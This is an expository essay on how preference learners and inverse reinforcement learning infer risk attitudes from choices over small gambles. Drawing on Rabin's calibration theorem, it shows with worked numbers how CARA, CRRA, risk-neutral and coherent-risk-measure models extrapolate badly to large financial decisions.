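# Inferring human utility from small gambles and applying it to large decisions

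## How a learning system infers risk attitudes from choices

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from the choices they make. A *preference learner* is any system that does this, such as an automated financial adviser that turns a client's answers about bets into a portfolio, or a reward model that learns from people's rankings of a chatbot's answers to judge how good a new answer is. The most general method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts from behaviour and searches for the reward or utility function that would make that behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, econometricians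 had worked on the same problem for more than a decade, calling it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that the two have arrived at closely similar mathematics.

Choices reveal how a person feels about risk. Someone who prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing is risk averse, because the two options are worth the same on average and the person wants the one without risk.

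### What goes in and what comes out

A learning system uses a person's choices to estimate a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome the person might end up with, and a noise level, which measures how erratically the person follows that function. In new situations, the system picks the option that scores highest on the fitted function.

A system infers preferences so that it can handle new situations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car buyers. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not predict the effect of a lower tax from a summary of past purchases. The study's economists instead estimated what buyers wanted from a car and used those preferences to compute how the market would look at other tax rates. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give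 another reason to infer preferences rather than copy behaviour. If a person chooses badly by their own standards, a system that has learned those standards can search for a better decision rule.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, propose the same plan for risk. They train language models to choose between lotteries according to a given utility function. They intend the function to come from a survey of the person or company using the model, so that when the model decides on the user's behalf, it takes risks similar to those the user would take.

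### Expected utility, and where risk aversion comes from in it

Suppose a person with $300,000 of wealth narrowly rejects a bet on a fair coin that would win them $110 on heads and lose them $100 on tails, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of such decisions. Write w for present wealth, u for the utility function, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the gains and losses that a gamble may bring, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The expected utility of the gamble is

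EU = p₁·u(w + x₁) + p₂·u(w + x₂) + …

and the person accepts if this exceeds u(w), the utility of staying put. The quantity inside the brackets is *final wealth*, total wealth after the gamble is over. On this account heads does not count as a win of $110. It counts as a life with $300,110 in place of a life with $300,000.

A utility function is *concave* if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so that its graph bends downward. This property is called diminishing marginal utility. With u(w) = ln w, for example, an extra dollar adds half as much utility at $300,000 of wealth as at $150,000. Concavity makes a person risk averse because the dollars they could lose are worth more to them than the dollars they could gain. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, stresses that within expected utility theory, diminishing marginal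 utility is both sufficient and necessary for risk aversion. A learner built on this theory must therefore attribute a person's caution entirely to the curvature of their utility function.

Two further terms express the curvature of the utility function in dollars. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount c that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble, so u(w + c) = EU. The *risk premium* is the gamble's average gain minus c, the amount the person would give up to avoid the risk. The person offered the coin flip is roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the certainty equivalent is about zero and the risk premium is about $5, the flip's entire average gain.

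In practice a learner seldom searches over all concave curves. It assumes a family with one adjustable number, and two families dominate. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is

u(w) = −e^(−αw)

where a larger α means more caution. With α = 0.001 per dollar, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth a sure $380, and it is worth $380 to a pauper and a millionaire alike, because wealth drops out of the comparison. The unit of α matters. Wang and colleagues divide payoffs by 250 before they apply the formula, so an α of 2 in their experiments is 0.008 per unit of payoff.

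Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) is

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1

and here the caution is proportional. With γ = 2, an even chance of ending up with $200,000 or $400,000 is exactly as good as a certain $266,667. Divide both outcomes by ten and the certain amount divides by ten as well.

### Why small bets should hardly matter

Any smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification, and a straight utility function means indifference to risk. An expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function should therefore judge small bets almost entirely by their average payoffs. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1992; first published in 1964) expresses this as a formula that economists still use.

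The derivation is short. Near present wealth, u(w + x) is approximately u(w) + u′(w)·x + ½u″(w)·x². Take a bet with average gain μ and variance σ², average this expression over its outcomes, and ask which sure amount c gives the same utility. For small bets the answer is

c ≈ μ − ½·r(w)·σ², with r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w)

Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, describe r(w) as a measure of risk aversion at a particular wealth w. Under CARA, r(w) equals α everywhere, so the risk premium is about α/2 times the gamble's variance. Under CRRA, it equals γ/w, so it shrinks as the person gets richer.

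If a bet shrinks to a tenth of its size, its average gain falls to a tenth, but its variance and the premium both fall to a hundredth. The gain therefore exceeds the premium once the bet is small enough. Kenneth Arrow stated in 1971 that an expected utility maximiser with a differentiable utility function will always want a sufficiently small stake in a bet that is favourable on average. Rabin adds that fewer economists appreciate how large a bet can be while the maximiser stays nearly risk-neutral. The table gives the arithmetic for logarithmic utility and $300,000 of wealth.

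| 50-50 bet | Average gain | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $100 / gain $110 | $5 | $4.98 | $0.02 |
| lose $1,000 / gain $1,100 | $50 | $48.16 | $1.84 |
| lose $10,000 / gain $11,000 | $500 | $316.50 | $183.50 |
| lose $100,000 / gain $110,000 | $5,000 | −$13,644 | $18,644 |

This person seems sensible. Their caution amounts to two cents when $100 is at risk, but leads them to refuse the bet when a third of their wealth is at risk. At these odds, they accept any bet whose possible loss is less than one eleventh of their wealth, about $27,000.

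The coin bet has a variance of 11,025, and for the person to refuse it, their risk premium must be at least $5. Pratt's formula then requires an α of about 0.0009 per dollar (solving the equation exactly gives 0.00091). With CRRA utility and $300,000 of wealth, the same refusal requires a γ of about 272. By comparison, Wang and colleagues describe a γ of 0.71 as slight risk aversion and a γ of 1 as moderate.

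### How a fit turns refusals into curvature

People are not perfectly consistent. The same person may refuse the coin flip on Monday and accept it on Thursday, and a model without randomness would have to call that impossible. Nearly all preference learners therefore add *choice noise*, most often through the logit rule:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(EU − u(w))))

If the two options have equal utility, the probability of acceptance is one half. It rises to 73 percent when accepting is better by enough to make the exponent −1, and to 88 percent when the exponent is −2. The constant β sets how strongly a given difference in utility affects the probability. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls the rule Boltzmann rationality and β the rationality constant. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows the choices approach perfect optimality.

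The two fields that use the rule interpret the noise differently. Econometricians, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume that the person always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer sees only in part. IRL researchers get the same formula by rewarding the decision-maker for some randomness, so the difference in interpretation doesn't affect the fitting.

Imagine now that a learner watches the person with $300,000 answer a series of offers, each a coin flip with a loss of $100 and a gain that varies from $101 to $130. The person mostly refuses gains below $110 and mostly accepts gains above it. The learner tries out pairs of values for α and β. For each pair, the logit rule gives a probability to every choice that the person actually made, and the product of those probabilities is the *likelihood* of the pair. The learner keeps the pair with the highest likelihood. (Wang and colleagues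 use a Bayesian version, which starts from a rough prior guess about the parameters and lets the likelihood correct it.)

The system infers α and β from different features of the choices. Each α implies a gain at which the person should switch from refusing to accepting: $105.26 if α is 0.0005, $111.12 if it is 0.001, and $125.13 if it is 0.002. The location of the switch therefore determines the curvature, and a switch around $110 gives an α of roughly 0.0009. The sharpness of the switch determines the noise, so β is higher for a person who refuses everything below $110 and accepts everything above it than for one who wavers between $105 and $115.

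Noise is a poor explanation for consistent refusals if the utility curve is nearly straight. Logarithmic utility puts the switch at $100.03, so accepting the $110 flip has the higher utility. The logit rule always gives the higher-utility option a better than even chance, so noise can raise the probability of refusal towards one half but never past it. If the person refuses the $110 flip ten times out of ten, the probability of that record under logarithmic utility is below 1 in 1,024 whatever the value of β. An α somewhat above 0.00091 with little noise makes the same record close to certain, so the likelihood strongly favours a more curved utility function.

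This inference is correct if curvature is the reason for the refusals. The logit rule allows for random errors but not for a consistent motive that the utility function leaves out. A person who hates losing, suspects the coin, or never gambles would refuse the same bets and be assigned the same α. According to Chan and colleagues, the central assumption behind IRL is that people behave rationally with respect to their reward, and loss aversion is one of the known departures from it.

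### Why the observed choices are mostly small

To infer someone's risk attitudes, a learner needs to see them make risky choices. Laidlaw and Russell point out that choices between guaranteed payoffs contain little information about preferences. They note that researchers measuring risk attitudes commonly ask people to choose between a lottery and a sure amount, or between two lotteries, while varying the terms. Paying out these lotteries becomes expensive as the stakes rise. In the laboratory experiments that Rabin describes, participants could earn about $10 to $20. Paying 500 people $15 each costs $7,500. At a thousand times the stakes, the same experiment would cost $7.5 million, and if participants could also lose money at that scale, no ethics committee should approve it. Hypothetical questions about large sums avoid this expense, but respondents don't gain or lose money based on their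 answers.

Observing people in daily life also yields mostly small decisions, because these are more frequent. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences from 110 million trips in Google Maps, each of which was a minor choice. People make decisions about a house, a pension or a risky operation only a few times in their lives. Taxes, family, other people's advice and what the bank offered also affect these decisions, so even a complete record of one person's large decisions would contain only a handful of data points, and they would be hard to interpret. Some high-stakes decisions do recur. Laidlaw and Russell's running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a possible heart attack, but nothing comparable exists for a private person's savings.

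The usual check on a fitted model also doesn't test it on large decisions. Wang and colleagues rightly insist that a utility function should predict choices that weren't used to fit it before anyone interprets it, and they test this on held-back lotteries. But they generate those lotteries in the same way as the others, with average values between $100 and $1,000, so a good score shows only that the function predicts choices well at those stakes.

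An adviser that manages the person's pension may have to weigh a loss of $100,000, a thousand times the $100 loss in the coin flip. Its evidence about the utility function covers only final wealth from $299,900 to $300,130. Outside that range, it relies on a formula, such as CARA or CRRA, that the designer chose before seeing any data. Rabin's calibration theorem shows that even without a specific formula, concavity alone ties refusals of small gambles to refusals of large ones. It is therefore unclear how much of what the adviser applies to the larger decision is still the person's attitude to risk.

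## From a refused coin flip to an absurd utility function

Economists knew before Rabin's theorem that some utility functions turn mild caution about small sums into extreme caution about large ones. Rabin cites an example that Hansson published in 1988. If a person with CARA utility is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing, that person must prefer the $7 to any gamble with less than a 38 percent chance of winning, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

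In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Rabin proved his calibration theorem, which requires only that the utility function be increasing and concave, so Hansson's result can't be dismissed as an artifact of the CARA formula.

### What one refusal implies about the value of a dollar

Rabin explains the idea with a bet one tenth the size of the coin flip in the running example: an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If a person with wealth w refuses it, then

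u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10)

The eleven dollars above w add no more utility than the ten dollars below it. On average, then, each of the upper dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the lower ones. Because u is concave, the dollar at w + 11 is worth no more than the upper average, and the dollar at w − 10 is worth no less than the lower average. Writing u′ for marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, this gives

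u′(w + 11) ≤ (10/11)·u′(w − 10)

The two wealth levels are $21 apart, so marginal utility falls by at least 9 percent over that range. Under logarithmic utility, it would fall by only 0.007 percent for someone with $300,000.

Suppose the person would also refuse the bet if they were $21 richer. The same argument then applies between w + 11 and w + 32, and the value of a dollar falls to at most 10/11 of 10/11, or 83 percent of where it began. If the refusals continue as wealth rises, so does the decline. After t steps,

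u′(w + 21t) ≤ (10/11)^t · u′(w)

At $210 above present wealth, a dollar is worth at most 39 percent of what it is worth now, and at $840 about 2 percent. Rabin's own figures fall faster, to at most 15 percent at $220 and one two-thousandth at $880. *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* (Collins, 2019) reworks the arithmetic and attributes the difference to the length of the step. In any stretch of $11, the last $10 provide at most 10/11 of the utility, since later dollars are worth less. The next $11 cannot be worth more than those $10, or the person would accept the bet. The average value of a dollar therefore falls by at least one eleventh every $11.

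A geometric decline puts a ceiling on what any prize can be worth. Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, mainly want to limit the theorem's reach, but they also give an accessible proof of this part. They use the full-sized bet, lose $100 or gain $110, so each step is $210 long. Count the value of a dollar at present wealth as 1. The first $210 gained is worth at most 210, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, and the whole infinite series comes to

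210·(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210·11 = 2,310

Losses go the other way. The first $210 lost costs at least 210, the next at least 1.1 times as much, and eight such steps cost at least

210·(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402

Eight steps add up to $1,680. Losing that much would lower the person's utility by more than any gain could raise it, so the person refuses every 50-50 bet with a possible loss of $1,680 or more.

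### The theorem and its numbers

For the general statement, let l be the loss and g the gain in the small bet, with g larger than l but no more than twice as large. Assume that the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, and write r for u(w) − u(w − l), the utility of the last l dollars they own. Then for a gain of x,

u(w + x) − u(w) ≤ r·[1 + l/g + (l/g)² + … + (l/g)^m], with m = x/g rounded down

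and for a loss of x, where x is at least 2l,

u(w) − u(w − x) ≥ 2r·[1 + g/l + (g/l)² + … + (g/l)^(n−1)], with n = x/(2l) rounded down

Collins found errors in the published formulas, and these are his corrected versions, which reproduce Rabin's figures. As the stakes grow, the upper limit on the utility gained approaches r·g/(g − l), while the lower limit on the utility lost grows indefinitely. Under the corollary, the person must refuse an even bet if the lower limit for the loss exceeds the upper limit for the gain. For the $100/$110 bet, the upper limit for gains is 11r. A loss of $1,000 gives n = 5 and lowers utility by at least 12.2r, so the person will not risk $1,000 on a coin flip, however large the prize.

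Rabin computed many such pairs. A selection:

| Even bet refused | At what wealth | Even bet the person must then refuse |
|---|---|---|
| lose $100 / gain $101 | every level | lose $8,000 / gain $34,940 |
| lose $100 / gain $101 | every level | lose $10,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $100 / gain $105 | every level | lose $1,000 / gain $1,570 |
| lose $100 / gain $105 | every level | lose $2,000 / gain any sum |
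| lose $100 / gain $110 | every level | lose $1,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 / gain $1,050 | every level | lose $20,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | below $300,000 | from $290,000: lose $1,000 / gain $718,190 |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | below $300,000 | from $290,000: lose $2,000 / gain $12 million |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | below $300,000 | from $290,000: lose $20,000 / gain $160 billion |
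| lose $100 / gain $125 | below $100,000 | from $90,000: lose $600 / gain $36 billion |

The last four rows rest on much weaker assumptions than the others. Rabin assumes only that the utility function does not bend upward above the stated wealth level. It may even be a straight line there, so that each further dollar is worth as much as the one before. But the value of a dollar has already fallen sharply by that point. There are 90 steps of $110 between $290,000 and $300,000, and each multiplies the value of a dollar by at most 10/11. Since (10/11)^90 is about 0.02 percent, a million dollars on top of the $300,000 is worth at most as much as about $190 is to the person at $290,000.

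Collins adds that only the width of the wealth range over which someone refuses the bet matters, not its position. Someone with a few thousand dollars who refuses the $100/$110 bet up to a wealth of $11,000 can face the same absurd implications as someone with $290,000. He finds refusal up to $11,000 easier to believe than refusal at every level of wealth, and it probably is, because $100 matters a lot to someone with so little.

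### A learner fitted to the coin flip

For the person with $300,000, the CARA fit gave an α of about 0.00091 per dollar. At that value, refusing and accepting the $100/$110 flip are equally good:

½·e^(100α) + ½·e^(−110α) = 1

With the more exact α of 0.000908, the two exponentials are 1.0951 and 0.9049. The fit works well for bets of this size, but problems arise when an adviser applies the same α to larger sums.

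Take an even bet between losing L dollars and winning a prize of unlimited size. CARA utility never rises above zero. Measured in units of e^(−αw), staying put scores −1, the unlimited prize scores 0 and the loss scores −e^(αL). The bet is worth taking only if ½·e^(αL) is below 1, which means

L < ln 2 / α = 0.6931 / 0.000908 ≈ $763

The fitted agent therefore turns down every coin flip that risks more than $763, a quarter of one percent of the person's wealth. The threshold in Rabin's general proof is higher, at $1,000, because the proof has to hold for all concave curves.

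Insurance looks just as odd. Suppose the person faces a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000, an average loss of $500. The most they would pay to be rid of it is the premium P that solves

e^(αP) = 0.99 + 0.01·e^(50,000α)

Since 50,000α is 45.4, the second term on the right is around 10^17 and the 0.99 makes no difference. Taking logarithms,

P ≈ 50,000 − ln(100)/α ≈ 50,000 − 5,070 ≈ $44,900

That is ninety times the average loss. With logarithmic utility, the answer would be $546. The probability of the loss also matters little to the fitted agent. Under the formula for P, making the loss a hundred times less likely lowers the price by only about $5,070. The agent would pay about $34,800 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50,000, which is an average loss of five cents.

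For a pension, the relevant question is how much to put into shares. Rabin made a calculation of this kind for CARA investors, and Collins quotes his verdict that "no one believes they are this risk averse." Suppose that shares return 6 percentage points a year more than safe bonds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. By Pratt's formula, which is exact for CARA utility and normally distributed returns, X dollars in shares are worth 0.06X − ½α(0.2X)² to the investor. The best X is

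X = 0.06 / (0.04α) ≈ $1,650

An adviser using this α would put $1,650 of the $300,000 into shares and the rest into bonds. If the client inherited $30 million, the adviser would still keep $1,650 in shares.

CRRA utility at least lets risk-taking grow with wealth, and many economists find it the more realistic of the two families. For the same refusal, the fitted γ of about 272 solves

½·(1 + 110/300,000)^(1−γ) + ½·(1 − 100/300,000)^(1−γ) = 1

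When γ is above 1, CRRA utility also has a ceiling of zero, so some losses again outweigh any prize. For an even chance of losing a fraction f of wealth, the limit is

f = 1 − 2^(−1/(γ−1)) ≈ 0.0026

or 0.26 percent, which is $765 for this person. The premium against the 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 comes to about $45,700, slightly more than under CARA, because a CRRA agent grows more cautious as it gets poorer.

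The two fits agree so closely because Pratt's measure r(w) is almost identical for both at $300,000, since 272 divided by 300,000 is 0.00091. They differ noticeably only at very different levels of wealth. With $3 million, the CRRA agent would accept the $100/$110 flip but would refuse any coin flip that risks more than about $7,650. Kőszegi and Rabin give a similar example in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*. A person with CRRA utility and $1 million of lifetime wealth who refuses an even bet to lose $500 or gain $550 must also refuse to risk $4,000 for $100 trillion.

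### Larger bets give smaller estimates

The fitted coefficient also depends heavily on the size of the bets in the data. In the paper that contains the theorem, Rabin warned that researchers who estimate risk aversion from modest gambles will tend to get much higher figures than those who estimate it from large investments. The table reproduces this effect for a person with $300,000 in wealth who is just unwilling to take a bet at odds of 10 to 11 at each scale. The last column gives the loss above which the fitted CARA agent refuses an even bet, however large the prize.

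| Even bet just refused | Fitted α | Fitted γ | Loss that no prize can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $10 / gain $11 | 0.0091 | 2,725 | $76 |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | 0.00091 | 272 | $763 |
| lose $1,000 / gain $1,100 | 0.000091 | 27 | $7,630 |
| lose $10,000 / gain $11,000 | 0.0000091 | 2.7 | $76,300 |

Each tenfold increase in stakes cuts both coefficients to about a tenth. An ordinary person might dislike all four bets, yet no single α or γ describes that person's choices. For the same client, a learner trained on $10 questions would estimate a γ a thousand times as high as one trained on $10,000 questions. A client asked about small sums would also look far more risk-averse than a client asked about large ones, even if the two had the same attitude to risk.

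### The assumption about other levels of wealth

The main objection is that the theorem needs a person to refuse the bet over a wide range of wealth, while their choices today show only what they do at today's wealth. Gelman, in *Loss aversion etc*, calls this premise translation invariance and regards it as the key assumption. He is not defending the classical theory, since he published a classroom version of the same paradox in 1998. In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2001), Cox and Sadiraj accept that the theorem has consequences for utility of final wealth if people refuse small bets as Rabin assumes.

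The argument depends heavily on its premise, because one refusal at one level of wealth implies almost nothing about large bets. For example, a utility function with a slope of 1.1 below $300,000 and 1 above it is concave, and it makes a person with exactly $300,000 indifferent to the $100/$110 flip. The same person would accept a flip that risked $10,000 to gain $11,100. With another $200, they would accept the small flip as well.

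Kőszegi and Rabin point to a 2006 study by Barberis, Huang and Thaler in which most respondents rejected the $500/$550 bet. The respondents included MBA students, financial advisers and investors whose median financial wealth was above $10 million. Under CRRA utility, refusing the bet with $10 million requires a γ of about 1,800. The study suggests that people go on refusing as their wealth changes, but it compares different people, who may have different utility functions, so a proper test has to change the wealth of the same person.

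Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, ran such a test on 590 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble that could pay less or more than that amount but paid slightly more on average. In one choice, the student could have $15 for certain or an even chance of $7 or $25. Another choice had the same possible loss of $8 and gain of $10, but the sure amount was $135. The experimenters treated the sure amount as an addition to the wealth the student had outside the laboratory. By their preferred estimate, students chose the safe option 68 percent of the time when the sure amount was $15 and 33 percent of the time when it was $135. Students switched from mostly safe to mostly risky choices at around $60. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise is false for these students but make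 no claim about other populations.

That seriously weakens the premise, at least among students, but it gives little support to the idea that people judge gambles by the utility of their final wealth. A utility function that explained the results this way would have to bend noticeably at a student's present wealth and straighten out within the next $120, even though the students had very different amounts of money. A more natural reading is that they compared the $8 at risk with the $15 on the screen and paid little attention to their bank balances.

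Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, defend expected utility with a different argument. A person who refuses a bet over a range of wealth levels must have at least a certain degree of risk aversion, and they compare this minimum with published estimates of risk aversion. As Safra and Segal (2006) summarise the argument in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, people with the moderate relative risk aversion that researchers observe must become less averse to a fixed bet as they get richer, and will accept it at some level of wealth.

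Safra and Segal reply that the range can be much narrower than Rabin's first examples suggest. If a person refuses the $100/$110 bet at every wealth level from their present wealth to $20,000 above it, they must also refuse an even bet to lose $3,450 or gain $10 million. The same person would not pay four cents for a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million. If the refusals instead cover the $30,000 below present wealth, the person must turn down a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000. A constant attitude to a $100 bet is much more plausible over a $30,000 range than from poverty to great wealth.

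None of these papers is about learning systems, so applying them to a preference learner requires inference. The objection seems sound as a criticism of Rabin's premise, but it doesn't seem to protect a learner that fits CARA, because CARA assumes that premise. Under CARA, a person who refuses a bet at a wealth of $300,000 also refuses it at $3,000 and at $30 million. The designer builds in those refusals by choosing the formula, even if the data contain no choices at other levels of wealth.

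CRRA gives a weaker version. The fitted agent refuses the $100/$110 bet at every wealth below $300,000 and accepts it above. Gelman remarks that power-law utility, which includes CRRA, would not show substantial aversion to small risks across a wide range of wealth. This is true of the moderate exponents economists usually have in mind, but at a γ of 272 the aversion fades very slowly. The agent still refuses to risk $100 for $109 when its wealth is $310,000, and for $108 when its wealth is $350,000. The refusals below $300,000 span a far wider range of wealth than the $30,000 that Safra and Segal need. The agent also goes well beyond their example, since it would turn down a bet with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $30,000, however large the sum it would otherwise be certain to win.

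The defence by Palacios-Huerta and Serrano doesn't help the learner either. An economist who has seen other estimates of γ can dismiss 272 as unrealistic and conclude that an expected utility maximiser would have taken the bet, but the person refused it. A learner that must explain the refusals through curvature will infer a γ of 272 unless a strong prior prevents it, and with such a prior it will mispredict the person's choices on small bets.

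Cox and Sadiraj propose a different way out, which is to change what the utility function measures. Expected utility theory does not require the outcomes to be levels of final wealth. They can be the amounts won and lost, as in much of the theory of auctions, and then the person's wealth never enters the calculation. Cox and Sadiraj construct a utility function of this kind that rejects the $100/$110 bet at all levels of wealth but accepts an even bet to lose $1,680 or gain $3,412. Rabin's argument cannot touch it, since a refusal that recurs at each level of wealth is now the same fact about the same stretch of the curve. (Rabin himself favours loss aversion as the explanation, which also works with gains and losses.)

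A learner that scores gains and losses instead of final wealth can still go wrong if it fits a strongly curved function to refusals over a wide range of sure gains. Cox and Sadiraj consider a person who prefers a sure gain of x dollars to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110 for every x above $100. They prove that, if this person has a concave utility function of gains, he or she must also prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or another prize, however large. Loss aversion cannot explain these choices, because nobody in the example loses money. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people really make such choices. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) reach a broader impossibility result for people who take their other risks into account.

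## Where current learning methods place risk aversion

A learner that assumes CARA or CRRA utility can fit a refused coin flip only through the curvature of the utility function. Other preference learners have different parameters, such as reward weights, distorted probabilities or an extra weight on losses. Whether they have the calibration problem depends on how those parameters affect predicted choices as the stakes grow.

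The designs can be compared by fitting each to a person who only just refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, then finding the smallest prize for which the fitted system would risk losing $100,000. Refusing a prize of $110,000 is reasonable because a third of the person's wealth is at stake, and someone with logarithmic utility would require $150,000. The CARA learner refuses the $100,000 risk whatever the prize. The dollar figures for the other designs come from applying their published formulas to the same flip.

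### Caution inside the reward

Most IRL systems assume that people judge an action by its average reward. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) called this the prevalent assumption in the field, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) still describes conventional IRL as matching only expected returns. Systems that learn rewards from people's comparisons often make the same assumption but add logit noise to the choices. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) calls this the noisy rational model and says it is popular in robotics because it is simple.

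These methods assume that people are risk neutral about reward, which does not always mean they are risk neutral about money. If the reward is a curved function of final wealth, its average is expected utility, and the calibration theorem applies in full. But many designers build the reward from hand-picked features, such as speed or the distance to the next car. The method must then attribute a refused bet to noise or to a weight on one of the features.

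Suppose first that the reward is the dollar payoff, so the model can treat a refusal only as noise. With a β of 0.01 per dollar, the model gives the person a 51 percent chance of accepting the $100/$110 flip. If both amounts are multiplied by 1,000, the average gain rises from $5 to $5,000, the exponent in the logit rule rises from 0.05 to 50, and acceptance becomes practically certain. The system would stake $100,000, a third of the person's wealth, on a coin flip for any prize over $100,000. If the person refuses the small flip every time, the fitted β falls to zero, and the model then predicts an even chance of acceptance for every bet.

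If the model also includes a feature for whether the person gambled at all, it can fit the refusals exactly by giving gambling a fixed penalty worth $5. The system then wrongly treats the person's caution about risk as a mild distaste for gambling. Because $5 hardly matters at the larger stakes, it accepts any gamble with a prize above $100,010.

*Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) shows a similar misplacement with real data. Twenty-three students in Beijing pumped up an on-screen balloon. Each pump earned 10 points, but the balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, and a burst wiped out that balloon's points. The best plan is to stop at 64 pumps, which would average about 48 pumps per balloon because half of all balloons burst by then. The students averaged 29. The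 researchers fitted a standard IRL model whose reward had eleven features, including the number of pumps so far and whether the balloon had burst at this point in the previous round. None of the features measured risk, so in the fitted model the cautious half of the students appeared to give more weight to past bursts.

That description might be right, because nobody had told the students how likely a burst was. But the features don't include payoffs, so the fitted model would predict the same number of pumps if each one earned 10,000 points.

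Singh and colleagues measured the distortion more directly in a driving game. Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on, sped up, braked or changed lanes. The researchers compared a risk-neutral model with one that had separate parameters for caution, training both on one minute of driving and testing them on another.

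One participant often braked in advance to keep a safe distance. The risk-neutral model explained this through the reward, giving a weight of 0.19 to the cost of being too close, compared with 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model, and only 0.23 to the cost of falling behind, compared with 0.64. An automated car that used the risk-neutral weights might hang back even behind a driver who never brakes. The misattribution was smaller for the most cautious participant. The two models assigned fairly similar weights, but the risk-neutral model predicted the driving less well.

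Rawat and Rust note that features inevitably miss things the demonstrator cared about, so better features can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. A reward model that scores text has a related weakness. If people rank "keep the money" above a description of the coin flip, the model learns to give such descriptions a low score, but that ranking does not determine how the score should change as the sums grow.

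Wu and colleagues' method learns a distribution of rewards for each action, where conventional IRL learns one number. But in their main experiments, they fix the attitude to risk before training. They use conditional value at risk at the 5 percent level, which scores a plan by the average of its worst 5 percent of outcomes. They include it mainly to help the system learn the reward distribution, and it suits that purpose. It would fail, however, as a model of the person with $300,000 at every scale. The worst 5 percent of a coin flip's outcomes are all losses, so the system would refuse to risk even one dollar on the flip, whatever the prize. That error comes from the designer's choice of 5 percent and would occur even if the person had never refused a bet.

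### Risk measures that grow in proportion

Singh and colleagues place caution in a *coherent risk measure*, a rule ρ that converts an uncertain cost Z into a single number. Such a rule must satisfy four axioms. A cost that is lower in every case must get a lower score, adding a sure amount must raise the score by that amount, and combining two risks must never score worse than the sum of their separate scores. The remaining axiom, positive homogeneity, decides what happens at larger stakes:

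ρ(kZ) = k·ρ(Z) for every k ≥ 0

If all the costs are 1,000 times as large, the score is too, so a bet that scores exactly zero at $100 also scores zero at $100,000.

A mathematical result about coherent measures explains how they represent caution. Each one is equivalent to taking the worst average cost over a set of possible probabilities. For the coin flip, let q be the highest probability of tails in that set. The person is just unwilling to bet if

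100q − 110(1 − q) = 0, so q = 110/210 ≈ 0.524

The learner infers from the refusal that the person treats a 50 percent chance of losing as if it were 52.4 percent. The same weighting makes a bet to lose $100,000 or gain $110,000 exactly neutral, so the system would risk the $100,000 for any prize above $110,000. Singh and colleagues had this advantage in mind, citing Rabin's theorem as a drawback of exponential utility, which has the same form as CARA and had long been popular in risk-sensitive control.

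Conditional value at risk, a coherent measure, reproduces this q at the 95.5 percent level, where it averages all but the best 4.5 percent of outcomes rather than only the worst 5 percent. To insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000, a system with this measure would pay at most $524, while the CARA learner fitted to the same refusal would pay about $44,900.

Proportional scaling creates a different problem because the system never becomes more cautious as a loss approaches everything the person owns. It would stake all $300,000 on a coin flip to win $331,000. With the returns assumed in the earlier pension example, the same measure values each dollar in shares at about 4 cents a year more than a dollar in bonds, after allowing for risk. This advantage is the same for every dollar, so the system puts the whole pension into shares and would borrow to buy more if it could. Positive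 homogeneity also helps only if the system judges each bet alone, because the impossibility result of Mu and colleagues covers people who take their other risks into account.

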